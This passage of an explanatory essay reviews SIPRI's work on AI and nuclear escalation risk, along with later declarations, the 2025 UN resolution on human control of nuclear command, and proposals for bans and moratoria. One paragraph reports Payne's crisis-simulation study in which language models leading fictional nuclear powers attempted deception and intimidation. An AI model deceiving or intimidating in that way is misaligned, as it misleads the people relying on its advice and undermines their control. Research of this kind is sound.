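But Boulanin and colleagues found the clearest risk of inadvertent escalation between Russia and the United States, the two states with the most equal nuclear arsenals. Their weapons were on alert and their relations were at their worst since the cold war. A weaker state can also add to the danger if it closes the gap with a weapon like Poseidon. Equality would not help if both sides could find each other's submarines, because each would then fear the other's first strike.

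A better rule is that AI destabilizes deterrence when it makes either side doubt that its weapons would survive. Asymmetry often causes that doubt, which is why the project's rule often holds. Alert levels and political relations affect how dangerous the doubt becomes.

### Inadvertent escalation

One workshop participant imagined a crisis near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base. Russian sensors detect an unknown underwater object that might be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States notices and does the same. The object is in fact a surveillance drone belonging to a US ally without nuclear weapons, which has lost control of it and has not told Washington.

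Boulanin and colleagues called this a remote possibility. The scenario ends with two nervous states on alert, well short of nuclear use. Its most useful detail is the ally's involvement, because a hotline between Moscow and Washington doesn't help much if Washington doesn't know whose drone it is.

One incident suggests that drones can also reduce tensions. In December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone, kept it for about a week and returned it, with no serious damage to relations. Seizing a submarine with a crew would have been more serious. An American participant concluded that drones would lead to more low-level clashes without raising the risk of escalation. But the incident happened in peacetime, and a country at war might react differently to a drone near its missile submarines' base.

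Deep fakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, could also mislead a government. In one scenario, someone fakes evidence that chemical or biological weapons have killed American soldiers in Syria, and people begin to ask whether the United States will retaliate with nuclear weapons. In another, a fake video shows the United States putting its nuclear forces on high alert, and other states do the same.

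Boulanin and colleagues thought this would require technical skill, data and a well-run campaign to spread the material, so few groups could manage it. Sauer had written a year earlier that various non-state actors could easily make deep fakes, and he has turned out to be right. Commercial tools now produce realistic video with sound from a written description, at a small fraction of the former cost and effort. Getting the right people to believe the video is still difficult. Intelligence agencies should eventually be able to expose a fake, but in a crisis they may have only minutes to do so.

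### Deliberate escalation

A government might also use nuclear weapons because software predicts that an enemy is about to attack. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to train the software on wargames, which are simpler than reality and may contain national prejudices about the enemy. Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly distinguish predicting where a missile will land, which depends on physics, from predicting what a leader intends.

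Even a very good program would mostly raise false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of planned attacks and gives a false warning in 1 per cent of the months when nobody is planning one. If someone is planning an attack in one month out of 10,000, about 99 of every 100 warnings will be false. Workshop participants expected governments to look for confirmation from other sources, perhaps waiting until they detected a launch.

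Many participants found it more plausible that a state losing a conventional war would turn to nuclear weapons to make up for its weakness. In the 1950s, the United States similarly planned to use tactical nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. AI could widen the gap in conventional strength, but Boulanin and colleagues considered AI a secondary factor in this scenario, since the two states would already have to be in a deep crisis or at war.

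### AI outside the nuclear forces

Chernavskikh and Palayer focused on AI in conventional forces, which often share equipment with nuclear ones. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. An attack on such equipment during a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one.

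Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, which is close to what the 2020 researchers feared, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But the attacks damaged only part of a very large arsenal, so we can infer less from them about how a state with a few dozen warheads would react.

Chernavskikh and Palayer also examined decision-support systems, software that summarizes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends what to do. Even a plain summary can push a commander towards escalation through its wording or omissions. They thought the danger would be greater where one leader can order a nuclear strike alone, as in the United States, Russia and France, than where several people must agree.

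In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) studied how language models behave in a crisis. He put them in charge of two fictional nuclear powers with roughly cold war capabilities, in disputes over matters such as territory or scarce resources. A model could announce one intention and then do something else, and it could remember its opponent's earlier moves. In results Payne called "sobering", the models produced some 760,000 words of strategic reasoning and attempted both deception and intimidation.

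These games are a reason to be careful about asking such models for advice, but they cannot show what governments would do. A model in a game does not risk losing a city and has no generals or allies to argue with. Its written reasoning also may not reveal why it made a choice.

### Could AI be the trigger?

Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone as "the determining trigger for nuclear weapon use". They thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. Most of their scenarios support this, because in them AI worsens a crisis that is already under way.

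Some recent writers are more alarmed. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the danger is already real. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

Slovic and Lin's argument is compatible with the 2020 conclusion, because in their account AI works through human weaknesses. But a conclusion about "AI alone" offers little reassurance, since wars rarely have a single cause. If AI raised the chance of a crisis ending in nuclear war from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, it would double the risk without being the sole trigger.

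## What did the project recommend, and what have states done since?

Boulanin and colleagues sorted the dangers into three levels. The broadest covers AI in general, because machine learning is unpredictable, autonomous machines are unreliable, and attackers can fool both. Military AI adds the risks of faster fighting, misread intentions, weaker human control over the use of force, and the technology's spread to armed groups. AI in or near nuclear forces can make a state doubt its ability to retaliate and can help turn a crisis into a nuclear war.

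The layers matter because different people have to deal with each one. Universities and the companies that build the software also have to help make machine learning predictable, because governments can't do that by negotiating with each other. Only nuclear-armed states can change how they launch their weapons. Progress on the general problems would still help with the nuclear ones, since commanders could control military AI better if engineers knew how to test it.

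The final report ends with four recommendations:

1. **Raise awareness.** Officials, companies and outside experts should develop a common vocabulary and a realistic idea of the danger, and they should talk to more than like-minded states.
2. **Increase transparency.** States should publish their AI strategies, their military doctrines on AI and the limits they place on AI in nuclear forces, so that rivals have less to guess about.
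3. **Solve problems jointly.** Nuclear-armed states should work together on AI safety and security, and on uses that benefit all of them, such as verifying arms control agreements.
4. **Agree on limits.** They should discuss, and possibly adopt, concrete restrictions on AI in nuclear forces.

The advice is deliberately cautious. Boulanin and colleagues thought a treaty could take decades and might end up with the weakest terms everyone could accept. A government can adopt its own measures quickly, but it can drop them just as quickly. They saw confidence-building measures as a useful compromise between the two.

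Some of these measures are practical. Governments could each name one contact point for military AI, because responsibility was scattered across ministries, and foreign officials didn't know whom to call. Governments could also announce exercises or peaceful seabed surveys that a rival might mistake for a threat. They could develop a shared way for underwater vehicles to identify themselves as friendly, although Boulanin and colleagues thought this less likely. Such a system might have helped with the stray drone that a workshop participant imagined near Murmansk.

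### Safeguards against a mistaken launch

The project based its most detailed advice on past failures. Boulanin and colleagues wanted states to keep early-warning systems separate from launch systems, with people as the only link between them. A faulty sensor could then mislead an officer in the position Petrov held in 1983, but it could not set off a launch by itself.

This doesn't help if the officer believes the machine, so they also recommended cross-checking results from different types of sensor and different pattern-recognition algorithms. If the algorithms use machine learning, engineers should train them on different data so that they don't share blind spots. Trained analysts should then compare the alert with human intelligence, and no government should decide to launch on the basis of a single source.

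People in charge can still make mistakes, as the Patriot crews did in Iraq, so Boulanin and colleagues also called for tests of a system's limits as well as its capabilities. Designers should test the controls with real users, measuring how well they understand the situation and how their bodies respond. Operators also need thorough training, and automation often increases the amount they need. Spreading decisions across the chain of command would give more people a chance to catch an error.

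The report recommends keeping machine learning out of the most critical parts of the nuclear forces, above all command and control, until someone finds a reliable way to test the technology.

These precautions are sensible, but most of them take time. A state that launches on warning has only minutes to compare sensors, consult analysts and involve more commanders. Whether a state can use these safeguards therefore depends partly on how quickly it thinks it must be ready to fire.

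### No first use and lower alert

Boulanin and colleagues thought one of the most effective ways to prevent escalation would be for every nuclear-armed state to adopt a clear no-first-use policy. They especially wanted Russia and the United States to do so, though they admitted that it would not solve every signalling problem that AI creates. In 2020, only China and India had such a policy.

Some workshop participants, notably Russians and Americans, disagreed that this would be good for stability. Boulanin and colleagues do not record these participants' arguments but describe the political obstacles. American allies in Europe and East Asia oppose the change, and statements from China and India had raised doubts about how long those countries would keep their own pledges.

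A pledge that a rival could break without notice is also unlikely to reassure a state that fears the rival's AI because it can't see what the software does. Lowering the alert status of weapons is more convincing because it physically delays a launch. China, India and Pakistan reportedly stored warheads apart from missiles in 2020 and would have needed at least a few days to launch, although their work on nuclear-armed submarines was changing this. Boulanin and colleagues wanted Russia and the United States to take their weapons off high alert too, but thought this was unrealistic at the time.

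Since then, states seem to have moved in the opposite direction. In an October 2025 SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues found that states with launch-on-warning postures appeared to be holding to them more firmly. The United States, citing China's new missile silos, has claimed that China may be adopting such a posture. Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of China's rocket force, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. Some analysts think India is also building this capability by keeping missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to mount the warheads in advance. China and India both still uphold no first use, which is compatible with launching on warning as long as the warning is correct.

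### A ban on fully automated command

Participants at SIPRI's workshops generally thought it was too early for an arms control agreement on AI. They also thought states could not sensibly limit military AI the way they limit missiles, because it has so many uses and changes so fast. They made an exception for full automation of nuclear command and control. According to Boulanin and colleagues, participants considered it morally wrong and thought it would dramatically increase the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation.

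Boulanin and colleagues therefore suggested that states might agree to prohibit such systems under international law. States would find the ban relatively easy to accept because they could keep using AI in sensors, planning and missiles.

It would also be very hard to verify. An automatic launch mode is software, so inspectors would have to read the code to be sure the mode wasn't there. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to let them, since anyone who knows how a launch system works is better placed to attack it.

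For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues thought the agreement might have no verification system, like the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty helped make biological weapons widely unacceptable, but the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. However, a state has less to gain from a secret automatic launch system than from a secret weapon, because an enemy that doesn't know about the system can't be deterred by it.

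States would also have to decide what "fully automated" means. Perimetr would presumably be legal if Hoffman's account of it is correct, but Russia might have to change it if Topychkanov's is correct.

Boulanin and colleagues offered some alternatives. States could accept a duty to keep meaningful human control over the launch decision, promise not to use AI-enabled cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, or agree where autonomous surveillance craft may go and for how long. Limits on surveillance craft look easiest to check, since a navy that finds a drone in a forbidden area doesn't need to know what software it runs.

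Boulanin and colleagues warned that such negotiations go slowly, citing the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. The warning was justified. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks ended in November 2026 with a watered-down agreement, after opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

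### What governments have promised

Governments have made more progress with declarations. The main ones differ in what they place under human control:

| Date | States | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | Supporters of a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States | Nuclear decision-making |
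| 16 November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

France, Britain and the United States made their commitment in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The 2024 blueprint came from a summit on responsible military AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the Chinese–American statement when they met in Lima.

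The Lima statement is politically the most important of these because it includes China, but it is also the narrowest. A president could comply with it while relying on software to detect an apparent attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, as long as the president gave the order. The 2022 commitment should rule out some of this because it also covers the actions that inform a decision, but it doesn't specify how closely a person must check a warning.

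The American commitment has continued under a new president. In its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), France repeated the 2022 wording on behalf of all three governments.

Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments worried in closed meetings that a promise of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of such objections, the United States dropped the principle from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

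### The General Assembly vote

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues reviewed the United Nations bodies that might discuss AI and nuclear weapons and found only one promising, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament makes decisions by consensus and had achieved nothing substantial in two decades.

In October 2025, Mexico submitted a draft resolution on the subject to the First Committee with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The committee approved it on 31 October. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

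The full UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December as resolution 80/23. In it, member states demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. They urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico assured delegates that it created no new process.

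The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports a final vote of 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. Australia had a similar complaint but voted in favour. The criticism is partly fair, since the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament and risk reduction but not, for example, for early warning. But it seems a weak reason to oppose a resolution that calls for human control, which all three governments say they already practise.

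Russia gave a fuller explanation, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called the resolution premature and said that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions. He also correctly noted that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control. But in the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called "meaningful" human control an inappropriate notion, so it has resisted discussion that might produce a definition.

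In *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (RSIS, 2026), Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore give Pakistan's reasons for abstaining. Pakistan argued that the resolution overlooked nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, and differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose. Both points are close to SIPRI's work.

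Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution matters because it created a place for continuing discussion. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an April 2026 analysis from the Indian think tank ORF, emphasizes more the rivalry and uneven commitments that limit the resolution. The vote supports the more pessimistic view for now, because the states with the most to do under the resolution refused to vote for it. However, the Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

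States also raised the issue while preparing for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April 2025, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, warned about design flaws, biased data and misuse of AI in a paper it submitted on emerging technologies. Boulanin and colleagues had not expected much from these conferences, where diplomats have a crowded agenda and may lack technical expertise.

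Much of this resembles SIPRI's 2020 recommendations, but that doesn't show that SIPRI caused it. Neither the resolution nor the joint French, British and American statement refers to the institute's work.

### What does "human control" mean?

SIPRI's researchers returned to the subject in 2025. In March, Su and colleagues wrote in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that international discussion had been limited and had centred on promises of human control. In their October report, which examines what those promises mean, they found that states broadly agree that humans should control nuclear decisions but haven't defined which actions this includes.

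A machine with a human "in the loop" usually waits for a person's approval, while one with a human "on the loop" goes ahead unless a person stops it. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but for other weapons it asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces has said that replacing humans in the nuclear decision is "currently impractical", which leaves open what Russia might do once the technology improves.

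According to Su and colleagues, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not yet taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Scale AI later counted more generously, listing seven states as committed to human control. The difference probably depends at least partly on whether a general's remark counts as a commitment.

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows why the definition matters. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which used AI for guidance and target recognition, and one strike hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. If software had made that assessment and an officer had approved it within 30 seconds, a human would have been in the loop but would have had little control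 over the decision.

The 2025 advice is more specific than the 2020 advice. Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to identify which features of AI they find destabilizing, then work out what could go wrong in each function of command and control. Governments could set stricter safety standards for AI in nuclear systems, much as the European Union's AI Act does for risky civilian uses. They could also include AI failures in their reviews to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches. States such as India and Pakistan could set up a hotline for AI incidents.

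Su and colleagues also propose rules about behaviour, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent incidents at sea. This is probably their best idea. A limit on how close an autonomous vessel may come to a submarine avoids much of the verification problem, because the other side can observe a violation without inspecting the vessel's code.

Su and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an example of an "easily achievable" goal. Unlike the ban discussed in 2020, this one would apply to the weapons themselves, such as a drone with a nuclear warhead. They say it might also need to cover platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not avoid the ban by relabelling them. The ban would then cover weapons that armed forces want for conventional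 wars. Russia would also have to give up or change Poseidon, if it works as reported.

In November 2023, the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, proposed a stricter approach in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report by Alice Saltini published with support from the US State Department. Saltini recommended that the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly agree to a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into nuclear command, control and communications that would last until they agreed on a full framework for assessing the risks. For less risky models, governments would hold official talks on keeping human control, while outside experts worked on practical ways to ensure it.

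Boulanin and colleagues had also wanted states to wait, but mainly as a precaution each could take by itself. Saltini wanted a joint halt on high-risk types of model. Unlike a ban on full automation, this could keep an unreliable model out of early warning even when a person makes the final decision. It would be harder to negotiate, though, because the five states would have to agree on which models are high-risk and trust one another not to use them.
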